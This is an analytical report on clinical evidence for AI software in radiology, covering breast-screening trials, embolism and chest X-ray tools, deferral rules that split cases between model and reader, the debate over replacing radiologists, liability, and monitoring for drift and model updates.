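The safety net gives more direct evidence, because it records radiologists' assessments before and after each alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on examinations they had just called unsuspicious. They changed their minds on 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer, accounting for 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. The researchers write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but every mammogram had two readers, and the other reader may already have flagged some of them. The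 radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. They also found 20 cancers among examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

As in Sweden, many of the extra cancers were in situ. The weighted rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that chance could explain. Eisemann and colleagues had no figures yet for interval cancers, so PRAIM can't confirm that the method is safe. It does support MASAI's finding that radiologists detect more cancers with a model, and it covers many more readers and machines.

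### The model as an extra reader

Two other studies avoided PRAIM's problem by having radiologists and the software read every mammogram. The software read them independently, and the radiologists didn't see its results until they had finished their own readings. This let researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women.

ScreenTrustCAD, in Sweden, was the first of these. A mammogram went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist flagged it or the software's score was above a set limit. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that adding the software to the two radiologists increased detection. Eisemann and colleagues reported that one radiologist with the software detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%), with 4% fewer recalls.

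The result for replacing one radiologist with a program was calculated from mammograms that two radiologists had read. Radiologists may read differently when they know a colleague will also look than when they are paired only with a program, and the study couldn't measure that difference.

Lehnen and colleagues ran a similar study at their own screening unit in Germany, with 15,356 women and nearly the same version of Transpara as in MASAI. Two radiologists found 105 cancers, and the software found 102, including ten that the radiologists missed, for a total of 115. Adding the software raised the number of women discussed at the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number recalled from 689 to 838, or about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each additional cancer.

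Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, all of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive subtype. The software missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including 4 of the 12 triple-negative ones, an aggressive type that doesn't respond to several of the usual drugs. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that human readers remain essential. That is a sensible precaution, but an average single radiologist would have missed 2 of the 12, and a difference of two cancers could easily be chance. In the much larger MASAI trial, the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, which suggests that AI does not make screening worse at catching them.

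MASAI's procedure relies on a single radiologist to catch cancers that the model scores low. The 13 missed cancers all scored below 10 or got their score from a finding in the other breast, and under MASAI's rules nearly all of them would have gone to one radiologist. The average radiologist in the German study found only about three in four of all the cancers.

As in the Northwell aneurysm study, the count leaves out any cancer that all the readers missed, so these sensitivities are probably too high.

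### Blood clots in routine practice

Outside breast screening, most of the evidence comes from hospitals that installed a product and later looked at their records. In the largest such study in this report, Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors studied 117,063 CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The scans came from eight sites of one US health system between 2012 and 2024, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. The sites installed the software between August 2019 and July 2022, and records of its output exist for 53,880 scans.

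Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. Only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so even a radiologist who never looked at the software's output would agree with a reasonably accurate program more often on its negative results. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the low share of scans with clots could also explain it.

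Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags in the first year but 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors can't tell whether this was learning or automation bias. Suppose 88 of every 100 flags are correct, and in the first year radiologists reject the 12 wrong ones and 18 correct ones. If they reject only the 12 wrong ones in the second year, they have learned to use the software well. But they would also reject 12 flags if they rejected 4 wrong ones and 8 correct ones, and then they would be treating more patients for clots that don't exist.

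The software flagged about 11% of scans, so accepting 18 more flags in every 100 should add about two diagnoses per 100 scans. The researchers saw no lasting change in the overall monthly diagnosis rate, but it varied between 7% and 14% anyway, enough to hide a two-point increase.

Follow-up scans seem like a better way to find out whether the radiologist or the software was right. If a radiologist rejected a flag and a second scan within 30 days showed a clot, the software may have been right the first time. According to the main text, 1,375 of 35,896 patients had a second scan within 30 days, though one chart's caption gives 4,095 from a larger group. When the radiologist had rejected a flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the software agreed on a clot in 30.8% of the second scans and on no clot in 65.4%.

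Those percentages seem to describe only 26 patients, a number that fits both them and the paper's test statistics. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software agreed that 8 patients had a clot and 17 did not, and they disagreed about one.

The main problem is that clots change between scans, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it. Doctors treat a clot with drugs that stop it from growing while the body breaks it down, so a clear scan three weeks later is weak evidence about whether the first one showed a clot. Of the study's patients in whom the radiologist and the software both found a clot on the first scan, only 36.1% had one that both found on the second. A rejected flag is even harder to judge, because a small untreated clot can also dissolve, and a new one can form in a patient who had none. Patients rescanned within a month are also unusual, since most people who feel better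 don't have a second scan.

The follow-up scans therefore don't show whether the cause was learning or automation bias. To find out, a panel of experts could reread flagged scans from the first and second years without knowing the year, the software's output or the radiologist's decision. If radiologists had learned, they would have accepted more of the correct flags in the second year but no more of the wrong ones.

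It is also unclear whether the software helped anyone. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the installation and 10.3% after it. The average time from ordering a scan to a diagnosis rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. The software was supposed to move urgent scans up the queue, but the typical radiologist had already opened the scan before 99.7% of its alerts arrived. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many of these scans per month as before, which the researchers suggest may reflect higher productivity. However, the number of radiologists sharing the work fell from 309 to 187, so the increase could have happened without any software.

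The share of patients who died within 30 days of the scan rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, more than chance would easily explain, although the paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. These figures can't establish whether the software harmed patients or was safe, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. The sites adopted the software at different times, and the researchers plan to use this in a later analysis to separate its effects from these other changes.

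### Counts without a comparison group

Researchers presented results from 41 hospitals in Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania at the 2026 congress of the European Society for Medical Oncology. Between January 2025 and August 2026, software analysed 494,688 chest X-rays, and radiologists checked the ones it flagged. They sent 4,288 patients for further tests, and doctors confirmed 209 new lung cancers, according to Origo, a Hungarian news site. Another 245 patients were still waiting for a result.

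That is about one cancer for every 2,400 X-rays, or one for every 20 patients sent for tests so far. Of the 189 patients whose age was known, 45.5% were under 55 or at least 75, and so would not have qualified for lung-cancer screening. Finding a tumour on an X-ray taken for another reason could matter a great deal to these patients.

But the study had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 209 cancers doctors would have found without the software. Radiologists routinely find lung cancers on ordinary X-rays, and some of these patients may have had symptoms that would have led to a CT scan anyway. Of the cancers with a known stage, doctors diagnosed 44% before they had spread to distant organs, but nobody can tell whether that was earlier than usual. The count also leaves out cancers on X-rays that the software didn't flag, so it can't be used to estimate sensitivity.

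Software that drafts whole reports has even less independent evidence behind it. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the US radiology company Radiology Partners, published the largest set of figures in a November 2026 press release about its own models. The FDA hasn't authorized the models for sale, and radiologists at the parent company use them under a research protocol. By late October, the models had drafted nearly 8 million reports.

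The company ran the models on 237,905 past examinations that radiologists had read without AI. Expert radiologists then reviewed a sample of the cases in which the model's draft report, the original report or both contained a finding. They did not know which source each finding came from. The models' "enhanced detection", the company's term for additional findings that the experts confirmed, averaged about 40% across 50 conditions. On chest X-rays, the experts rated 91.2% of the drafts free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports.

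Hiding the source from the reviewers was good practice, but the 40% gain includes what the model added without subtracting what it missed. In the Northwell study of Aidoc's aneurysm software, the same calculation gives a gain of 39%, even though the software missed 30 aneurysms that the radiologists had found. In both studies, reviewers didn't look for findings that the model and the radiologist had both missed. The drafts' effect on patients would also depend on which findings radiologists kept and which errors they removed, and no radiologist had used the drafts on these examinations.

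Mosaic also reports that radiologists' efficiency rose by more than 27% on CT scans and 31% on X-rays once they had drafts. The figures cover only radiologists who had read at least 50 drafted examinations, which would leave out anyone who tried the software and soon gave up. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes in the same months, such as new reporting tools or easier cases. The company says it monitors how often radiologists keep or change the drafted findings, which is the right thing to measure, but the release doesn't include the results.

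### Where the benefit is shown

Randomized evidence indicates that, with a modern model, radiologists screening for breast cancer can do a little over half the usual number of readings without a large rise in interval cancers, and can find more cancers with no more false alarms. This evidence comes from a programme in which two radiologists would otherwise read every mammogram. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. A trial there would have to show that the model helps a radiologist reading alone, the setting in which the older software failed.

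Even in Sweden, finding these extra cancers has not yet been shown to save lives. After five years of use, the embolism software still has no proven benefit to patients. The chest X-ray and report-drafting results show that the software can find things worth a second look. A hospital that buys either kind of software today is relying on its supplier's claims, much as US clinics did with computer-aided detection, unless it measures the results itself.

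## Choosing who reads what

A hospital that buys a model has to decide which scans a radiologist will still read, and whether the radiologist sees the model's output before forming an opinion. These choices determine who, if anyone, could notice a given mistake.

### Six ways to divide the reading

| Arrangement | Errors a reader can still catch | Errors nobody will notice at the time | Reading time |
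|---|---|---|---|
| Advice during reading | Any visible error, unless the output sways the reader | Disease that both miss, or that the reader dismisses because the model left it unmarked | One reading per scan |
| Advice after a first read | Anything the reader finds unaided | Disease that both miss | One reading and a second look |
| Model as independent second reader | Anything on which the two disagree | Disease that both miss | One reading instead of two, plus time to settle disagreements |
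| Worklist triage | Any visible error, but perhaps later | Disease that the reader misses | Unchanged |
| Deferral | Errors on scans the model hands over | The model's confident errors | Only the scans handed over |
| Model alone on clearly normal images | False alarms, and misses on the remaining scans | Disease on any scan the model clears | Only the remaining scans |

Most detection software advises radiologists while they read, so they still look at every scan and could in principle catch any visible error. But in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers who could see the software's marks found only about half as many of the cancers it had missed as readers who could not.

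Showing the advice after a first read protects what the radiologist has already found. But *Who Goes First?* showed that readers then become less willing to accept the model's advice, even when it is right. This order also takes longer. In the prostate experiment by Chen and colleagues, it added about half a minute per scan, though practice may explain part of the difference because the faster readings came second.

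Using the model as an independent second reader avoids this problem, because the radiologist and the model each read the scan without the other's answer. If only one of them finds a cancer, the case goes to a discussion or a third reader. This saves time only where two people would otherwise read each scan, and resolving disagreements uses up some of the time saved.

With worklist triage, a wrong score delays a diagnosis but doesn't prevent it. Reordering helps only if scans wait long enough for their order to matter, which they rarely did in the embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors. Screening programmes also use "triage" to mean deciding how many people read a mammogram, as in the MASAI trial.

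### How deferral works

*Deferral* uses a rule to assign each case to either the model or a reader for diagnosis. The hospital derives the rule from past cases for which it knows the model's score, the reader's diagnosis and the true diagnosis.

In the invented example below, a hospital has 10,000 such scans, 100 of them from patients with the disease. The model labels a scan positive if it scores 0.5 or more. The hospital considers one missed case as harmful as 20 false alarms.

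| Model's score | Patients with / without disease | Model's misses / false alarms | Reader's misses / false alarms | Harm from model / reader | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 3 / 7,000 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 210 | 60 / 230 | Model |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 17 / 2,100 | 17 / 0 | 4 / 105 | 340 / 185 | Reader |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 / 700 | 0 / 700 | 5 / 100 | 700 / 200 | Reader |
| 0.8 or more | 50 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 6 / 40 | 100 / 160 | Model |

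When each band goes to whichever does less harm, the pair misses 12 cases and raises 305 false alarms. The reader alone would miss 16 and raise 455, and the model alone would miss 20 and raise 800. The reader also reads 2,847 scans instead of 10,000. The drawback is that the reader would have found two of the three cases the model misses in the top row.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a rule of this kind on past German mammograms. The company Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers. They set a lower threshold that 97% of known cancers exceeded and an upper one that 98% of healthy women fell below. The model cleared examinations under the lower threshold and flagged those over the upper one, and a radiologist read the rest. These are the results from two screening sites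 that had supplied no training data:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations the model cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, set to clear more | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model was worse than a radiologist overall, but it improved on the radiologist's results when it handled only the cases it classified with high confidence. A programme can adjust the thresholds to favour detection or save more work.

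However, the simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every call the model made. When Eisemann and colleagues later studied Vara's software in German clinics, radiologists rejected more than half of its alerts.

The data also contained only cancers that screening had found, so at least one of the two original readers had spotted each of them. The extra 2.6 points of sensitivity therefore come from cancers that one radiologist missed and the other caught, which a programme with two readers already finds. The study can't show whether deferral would find cancers that both readers miss, or how many of those the model would also mark as normal. If both readers used the rule, nobody would read the images for the roughly 3% of known cancers that fall below the lower threshold. Leibig and colleagues say that research on that arrangement should include interval cancers.

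### Learning the rule from few cases

Leibig and colleagues tried different pairs of thresholds and chose among those that did well on past cases. With only a few dozen cancers to learn from, many pairs can do equally well, and some of them will work badly on new patients. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed a system called CoDoC to deal with this. It makes the same comparison as the worked example, but at every score instead of in four bands. The rule amounts to calculating

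A(z) = λ · p(z | diseased) · [R₁(z) − M₁(z)] + (1 − λ) · p(z | healthy) · [R₀(z) − M₀(z)]

and sending the case to a reader whenever A(z) is positive. Here z is the model's score, and p(z | diseased) and p(z | healthy) measure how common that score is in each group. R₁ and R₀ are the reader's chances of being right about diseased and healthy patients with that score. M₁ is 1 if the model calls that score positive and 0 if not, and M₀ is the reverse. The hospital chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much finding disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms.

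CoDoC estimates these quantities by spreading each past case over nearby scores, so one unusual patient can't move a threshold far. With fewer than 1,000 past cases, this method worked better on new patients than searching for thresholds. With large datasets, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

On past mammograms from 25,856 British women, deferring only the difficult cases to the usual double reading cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 and found the same number of cancers. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. This was again a simulation, and radiologists who see only difficult cases may read them differently.

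Dvijotham and colleagues make the bolder claim that deferral to a single radiologist beat double reading with 15% of one reader's workload. In their table, deferral at that setting had a sensitivity of 64.4% and a specificity of 96.5%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for double reading. Their statistical tests treated a drop of up to 5 percentage points as no worse. With 414 cancers in the test, the 3.2-point drop in sensitivity means about 13 more missed cancers, which a screening programme might not accept for a small reduction in false alarms.

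Deferral also can't help if the model is more accurate than the reader at every score. The researchers tried it with five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and it improved three of them. For the two most accurate products, they then fitted the rule to the test cases themselves. This isn't a fair test of the rule, but it shows how well any rule based on the score could do. Even then, the rule hardly beat the product alone.

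### Why deferral fails on unfamiliar kinds of case

A rule based on the score treats everyone with a score of 0.1 alike. Suppose ten new patients in the worked example have a kind of disease that the past scans didn't include, and the model gives each of them 0.1. A reader would have found the disease in eight of them, but the rule leaves all ten to the model, which misses them all. Because no reader looked at the scans, there is no disagreement to alert anyone to the misses.

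Adding those ten patients to the past cases wouldn't fix the rule. The lowest band would then contain 13 diseased patients. Leaving the band to the model would cause 260 units of harm, and giving it to the reader would cause 270, because the reader's 210 false alarms among healthy patients would still outweigh the extra detections. The hospital would have to send that kind of scan to a reader whatever its score, and it can't do that until somebody has identified what kind of scan it is.

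Mistakes in the records can also make low scores look safer than they are, as when a cancer that everyone missed counts as a healthy case. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review that includes CoDoC, warns more generally that annotation errors and biases in training data can make such systems less reliable.

Deferral works better when the model's scores give some indication of where it is weak. In the British data, the model had much lower specificity than readers for women over 70. CoDoC was not given patients' ages, but it sent more of these women to a reader and recovered much, though not all, of the lost specificity. It also adapted to a new American screening population after tuning on local cases. Neither ability protects against a silent failure, where the model gives a diseased patient a confidently normal score.

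### Separate roles or shared reading

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology* for giving AI and radiologists separate jobs. They say radiologists who share a task with a model can't tell when to trust it, so they ignore good advice and follow bad advice. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three versions. In one, AI prepares the clinical background before a radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan and AI then drafts the report. The third divides the cases, with AI handling some, radiologists others, and both working on the rest.

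The first two leave the diagnosis with the radiologist. Only case allocation removes radiologists from some scans, and Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers it the most promising. He also expects hospitals to switch between versions. A trauma centre might have AI read overnight chest X-rays first, but have the doctor read first when teaching residents. Rajpurkar co-founded a company, a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, so he has a commercial interest in the question. But he and Topol call for pilot programmes in working clinics and for independent certification before hospitals rely on such arrangements.

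The evidence for their account of the problem is good, since the large chest X-ray experiment that Rajpurkar worked on found no average gain from assistance. The evidence for the remedy is weaker. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. But clinicians would then be reading the cases on which the AI isn't confident, and in the experiment the harm came from uncertain predictions. The proposal would need a second cutoff to identify predictions that are too uncertain to stand alone but still good enough to show clinicians.

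The best argument for shared reading is that allocating each scan to either a radiologist or a model leaves no second opinion to combine with the first. In the same experiment, a formula that combined the radiologist's judgement with the model's did better than the model alone. Radiologists can also use earlier scans, symptoms and the patient's history, which many models never receive. *Beyond autonomy*, an article that argues for AI "teammates" over AI doctors, makes a weaker case when it cites research in which experts abandoned correct judgements because AI disagreed. That finding is as much a reason to worry about teams as about autonomous software.

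Using an independent second reader preserves both opinions and keeps either from influencing the other, which answers much of Rajpurkar and Topol's complaint. However, it doesn't save work in a hospital with only one reader per scan.

### Replacing the first reader

Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospitals, wants to hand more of the reading to AI than most radiologists accept. On a panel in March 2026, he said hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if they overcame the regulatory obstacles. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he wants AI to read screening mammograms first, with radiologists checking the abnormal ones. He expects this to save money and give more women access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, told the same panel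 that it would be "a game-changer". The case for this approach is strongest where radiologists are scarce, since some women there would otherwise wait a long time or not be screened at all.

Another panellist, David Lubarsky, said the AI at his hospital network was "better than human beings" and that its negative results were wrong about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the "better than human beings" remark to Katz.) If 60 in every 10,000 women screened have cancer, three wrong negatives mean that the model missed about one cancer in 20. That may be a good result, but showing that the model beats radiologists would require their figure for the same women.

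The threshold for calling a scan abnormal also matters. In the study by Leibig and colleagues, a single threshold that cleared 91% of normal mammograms also cleared about 15% of the cancers. A lower threshold, which cleared 63% of normal mammograms, was set to clear only about 3% of cancers. Katz's outline, as reported, doesn't include a threshold.

The radiologist Mohammed Suhail responded quickly, telling Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately lead to patient harm and death. He offered no figures. The screening data don't support his claim for every use, but he may well be right about complex scans. The union Doctors Council (2026), whose members work in Katz's hospitals, said technology should strengthen physicians' judgement and not replace it.

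Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, disputed the savings from replacing radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports his estimate that radiology labour accounts for less than 1% of a $9.2 billion budget, so replacing every radiologist would save under $92 million a year. The system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. This is a good argument against expecting AI to fix a hospital's finances, but it doesn't address a shortage of readers.

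Seth makes the fullest reply in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. He is a neuroradiologist at Rad AI, a company that sells software to radiologists. He argues that most products look for one finding on one type of scan, while a radiologist checks dozens of structures and decides what matters for the patient. This argument is persuasive for an abdominal CT scan but less so for a screening mammogram, where the task is much narrower and most women are healthy.

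### Vara's certification

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced that its software had received European certification to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Vara says its software is the first breast AI certified to do this. Its earlier workflow only prefilled the report on a normal examination for a reader, according to Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a product register entry based on information from the vendor.

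The certificate covers organized screening, not women with symptoms or other diagnostic work. At least one radiologist must read every examination that the software doesn't clear. This rule could still allow a large cut in work. In a programme with double reading where the software clears 60% of examinations, the number of readings would fall by 60% if two radiologists read the rest and by 80% if one did.

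The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that in the main published evidence, radiologists still read every mammogram, including those the software had tagged as normal. That evidence comes from PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, which Vara describes as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. Vara hasn't named the body that assessed the product, and that body may have seen data the public hasn't.

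PRAIM gives a rough idea of the risk. The software tagged about 155,000 examinations in its group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. Without a reader, those 20 women would have received a normal result. They are about one in 7,700 of the women with a normal tag and 1.2% of all the cancers found in the group. But another 204 women had a cancer found after an alert made a radiologist reconsider, so a programme that used both the tags and the alerts could still find more cancers overall.

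However, the figure of 20 is a minimum. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag, which may have reassured them, and the study had no results for interval cancers. The certified product may also use a different threshold.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 3D mammograms that gives a less favourable estimate. Under the study's proposal, radiologists would read only the examinations a model rates as high risk. In 30,724 past examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. At usual detection rates, those missed cancers probably represent fewer than ten women, so the percentage is imprecise.

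Vara argues that programmes can't go on reading every mammogram twice when about 97% are normal and radiologists are in short supply. Its software returns a site to full reading if the signals it monitors move outside set limits. The company doesn't expect programmes to adopt the new arrangement immediately, and they can do so only if national guidelines allow it. A randomized trial that compared the arrangement with ordinary double reading and counted interval cancers would be much better evidence than PRAIM.

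### Who gets the blame

Reading order may affect a radiologist's legal risk as well as their accuracy. In a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read a scan only after the model flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the flag. If the jurors were split evenly between the two versions, a gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

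Radiologists therefore have a reason to want to read scans first without the model, even if this takes longer. A hospital that shows the model's flag from the start may save time but leave its radiologists more exposed to liability. They could protect themselves by recalling everyone the model flags, but this would lead to unnecessary tests. Mock jurors don't hear weeks of expert evidence, though, so the percentages are a poor guide to actual verdicts.

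The experiment doesn't cover scans that no radiologist read. Seth warns that the hospital, the provider and the vendor could then dispute who is responsible, and says vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Vara's certificate permits the software to report alone, but that doesn't by itself settle who compensates a woman whose cancer it missed. A programme should have that in writing before it lets any mammogram go unread by a radiologist.

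### Which arrangement suits which clinic

Showing the model's marks during the first read makes most sense where one radiologist reads each scan and tends to overlook findings the model marks reliably. Showing them after the first read is worth the extra time when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but not where radiologists already dismiss most of the model's correct marks.

A programme that already has two people read each image can replace one of them with a model and still have a person look at every image. This works best if the radiologist and the model miss different cancers, and if the programme has enough experienced readers to settle disagreements. Worklist triage suits hospitals with long queues, for conditions that become dangerous within hours, such as a brain haemorrhage, but it adds little when the queue is short.

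Deferral needs more preparation because the hospital must have past cases with reliable diagnoses, including disease that readers missed at the time. Those cases must show that the reader is better at some scores and the model at others. Types of scans that are rare in those records should go to a reader regardless of the score.

Letting a model clear normal images without a human reader is easiest to defend in repeated screening such as mammography, where nearly everyone is healthy, readers are scarce and a woman whose cancer is missed will have another mammogram in two or three years. Some missed cancers will grow dangerous before then, so the programme has to follow up the women the model cleared and have radiologists reread a random sample of their mammograms. An emergency department has no later screening round to catch a missed bleed, so it should have a person read every scan.

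## Monitoring the model and the readers after installation

A model that passed every test can still become less accurate after installation, and the way readers interpret scans changes as they get used to the software. To detect either change, a hospital needs to record the same information for every scan: the scanner and its settings, the software version, the model's score and threshold, and the reader's decisions before and after seeing the output. It also needs the patient's eventual diagnosis, which can take months or years to arrive. Until then, the hospital has to look for signs of trouble in the other records.

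### Changes in the images

*Drift* is a change over time in the images a model receives. A program can look for drift without knowing any diagnoses by comparing recent images with older ones. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. The X-rays dated from 2016 to 2020, so they included a real change to look for, the arrival of COVID-19. One network reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers describing the image, and a diagnostic model added its scores for 14 findings. A statistical test then compared these values between two periods.

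The diagnostic model's average AUC barely changed during the first wave of the pandemic, although the X-rays obviously had. That average covered only 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19. The test on images and scores detected the start and end of the wave, but with a delay.

That test could also miss large changes. Kore and colleagues deliberately altered the mix of patients and compared 4,000 X-rays from the usual mix with 4,000 from the altered one. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 set off the alarm, but it took 30% more patients over 65 or 40% more men to do the same. With samples of 500, the test never detected the extra men. A hospital that takes 40 chest X-rays a day would need 100 days to collect 4,000, so a sensitive test would be slow there.

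Conversely, a very sensitive statistic can raise an alarm over changes that don't affect any patient. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran them through two public models. An alarm based on the models' internal summaries of the images went off in 97% of the tests, compared with 52% for an alarm based on the models' outputs. When the researchers changed the internal summaries without changing any output, the summary-based alarm went off all six times and the output-based alarm never did.

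The average change in the models' probabilities best tracked how much less accurate those probabilities had become. But when Badea and colleagues measured harm by the loss of AUC, or by worse decisions at a fixed threshold, a statistic based on the internal summaries did best. Both models performed poorly even on unaltered images, and real drift may not resemble a rotated X-ray, so I wouldn't use this ranking to choose a product's alarm. The study does show that an alarm alone can't establish harm, so a hospital should respond to one by confirming the diagnoses on a fresh sample of scans.

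The sample used to check the model has to match the current patients. Suppose a hospital tests the model every month on scans from 90 men and 10 women, and the model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women. The check gives an accuracy of 89%. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, true accuracy falls to 81%, but the monthly check still gives 89%. Kore and colleagues recommend drift statistics partly so that auditors can tell when their sample is out of date.

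### Changes in the outputs

The *flag rate*, the share of scans that the model calls positive, is the easiest output to watch. It rises noticeably when false alarms increase, but when a disease is rare, it barely changes if the model misses more cases. Among 10,000 screening mammograms with 60 cancers, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 1,048. If specificity falls to 88%, it flags 1,247. If sensitivity falls to 70% while specificity stays at 90%, the model misses 12 more cancers and flags 1,036. That drop of 12 flags would be hard to notice, because chance alone often moves the total by 30 or more.

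The *disagreement rate* is more informative if the hospital counts the flags readers reject separately from the findings they add. A fall in added findings could mean that the model is missing less disease or that readers have stopped looking for what it misses. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right, as with the rejected embolism flags described earlier, but an expert can help by rereading a sample of the disagreements.

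Of these checks, only a review of *agreed negatives*, scans that both the reader and the model called clear, can expose errors they share. The hospital gives an expert a random sample of these scans, preferably mixed with some known to show disease so that the expert doesn't expect every scan to be normal.

The sample has to be large. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 past examinations from BreastScreen Norway, each of which two radiologists had also read. The newer version gave 80,483 examinations a low score (1 to 7 out of 10). Of the women with low scores, 67 had an interval cancer within two years, or about one in 1,200.

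Most of those cancers were probably not visible at the time. Larsen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers judged that 20% to 30% of interval cancers had been missed. If 25% were missed, about one in 4,800 low-scoring examinations would contain a cancer that an expert could find. The table compares this with the rough estimate from the Northwell aneurysm study, on the assumption that the expert finds everything that is visible.

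| Setting | Shared misses | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Brain aneurysms on CT | 1 in 240 | 720 |
| Low-scoring mammograms | 1 in 4,800 | 14,400 |

Reviewing 14,400 mammograms at 25 seconds each would take 100 hours and would find three missed cancers on average. That is too few to tell whether shared misses are becoming more common. If their rate doubled, the expected number would rise to six. A programme that raised an alarm at seven or more, to keep false alarms rare, would fail to detect the doubling about six times in ten.

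A hospital is more likely to find shared misses if it samples more heavily where they are more common. In Norway, interval cancers followed about one in 560 examinations with a score of 8 or 9, roughly twice the rate for lower scores. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because silent failures occur there.

Screening programmes can also reduce the reviewing work by waiting for interval cancers to appear in the cancer registry and having experts review only those women's earlier mammograms. In the Norwegian data, this would have meant reviewing 200 examinations. However, the results arrive up to two years late, and the model may have changed by then.

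### When the manufacturer updates the model

Larsen and colleagues compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1, which became available for clinical use in December 2024. The radiologists had read all the mammograms without either version. The table shows how many examinations got the top score of 10.

| Examinations | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
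| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| 3,071 false alarms by the radiologists | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

The update improved the scores for cancers that radiologists had found, but not for those diagnosed later. It also gave the top score to more of the women the radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. Both changes make the software agree more with the radiologists, including when they are wrong, so a model can become more accurate this way without becoming more useful to them.

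Many individual scores for interval cancers also changed, although the totals were nearly identical. The new version raised 23 of these cancers to a score of 10 and lowered 24 from it. For 20 of those 24, the old version had given a 10 to a mammogram that both radiologists called normal. Larsen and colleagues didn't check whether the software had marked the right spot, so some of the old high scores may have been correct only by chance.

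MASAI, the Swedish randomized trial, used version 1.7, so a programme that uses version 2.1 is relying on a trial of a different model. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the newer version might raise cancer detection further, which is plausible. But MASAI's main result was about interval cancers, and here the update made no overall difference to those. Under the trial's rules, only examinations scoring 10 got two readers, so the 24 downgraded interval cancers would have lost their second reader, along with 11 of the cancers found at screening. There is no evidence here that version 2.1 is less safe.

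A hospital can keep a fixed set of past scans with known diagnoses and run every new version of the model on it before switching. It should compare the results case by case as well as in total. In a letter to the FDA, RSNA (2026) asked that manufacturers publish detailed version histories and give radiologists long-term access to old versions. Without the old version, a hospital that notices a problem after an update can't easily tell whether the new software or a change in its patients caused it.

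### Automatic fallback

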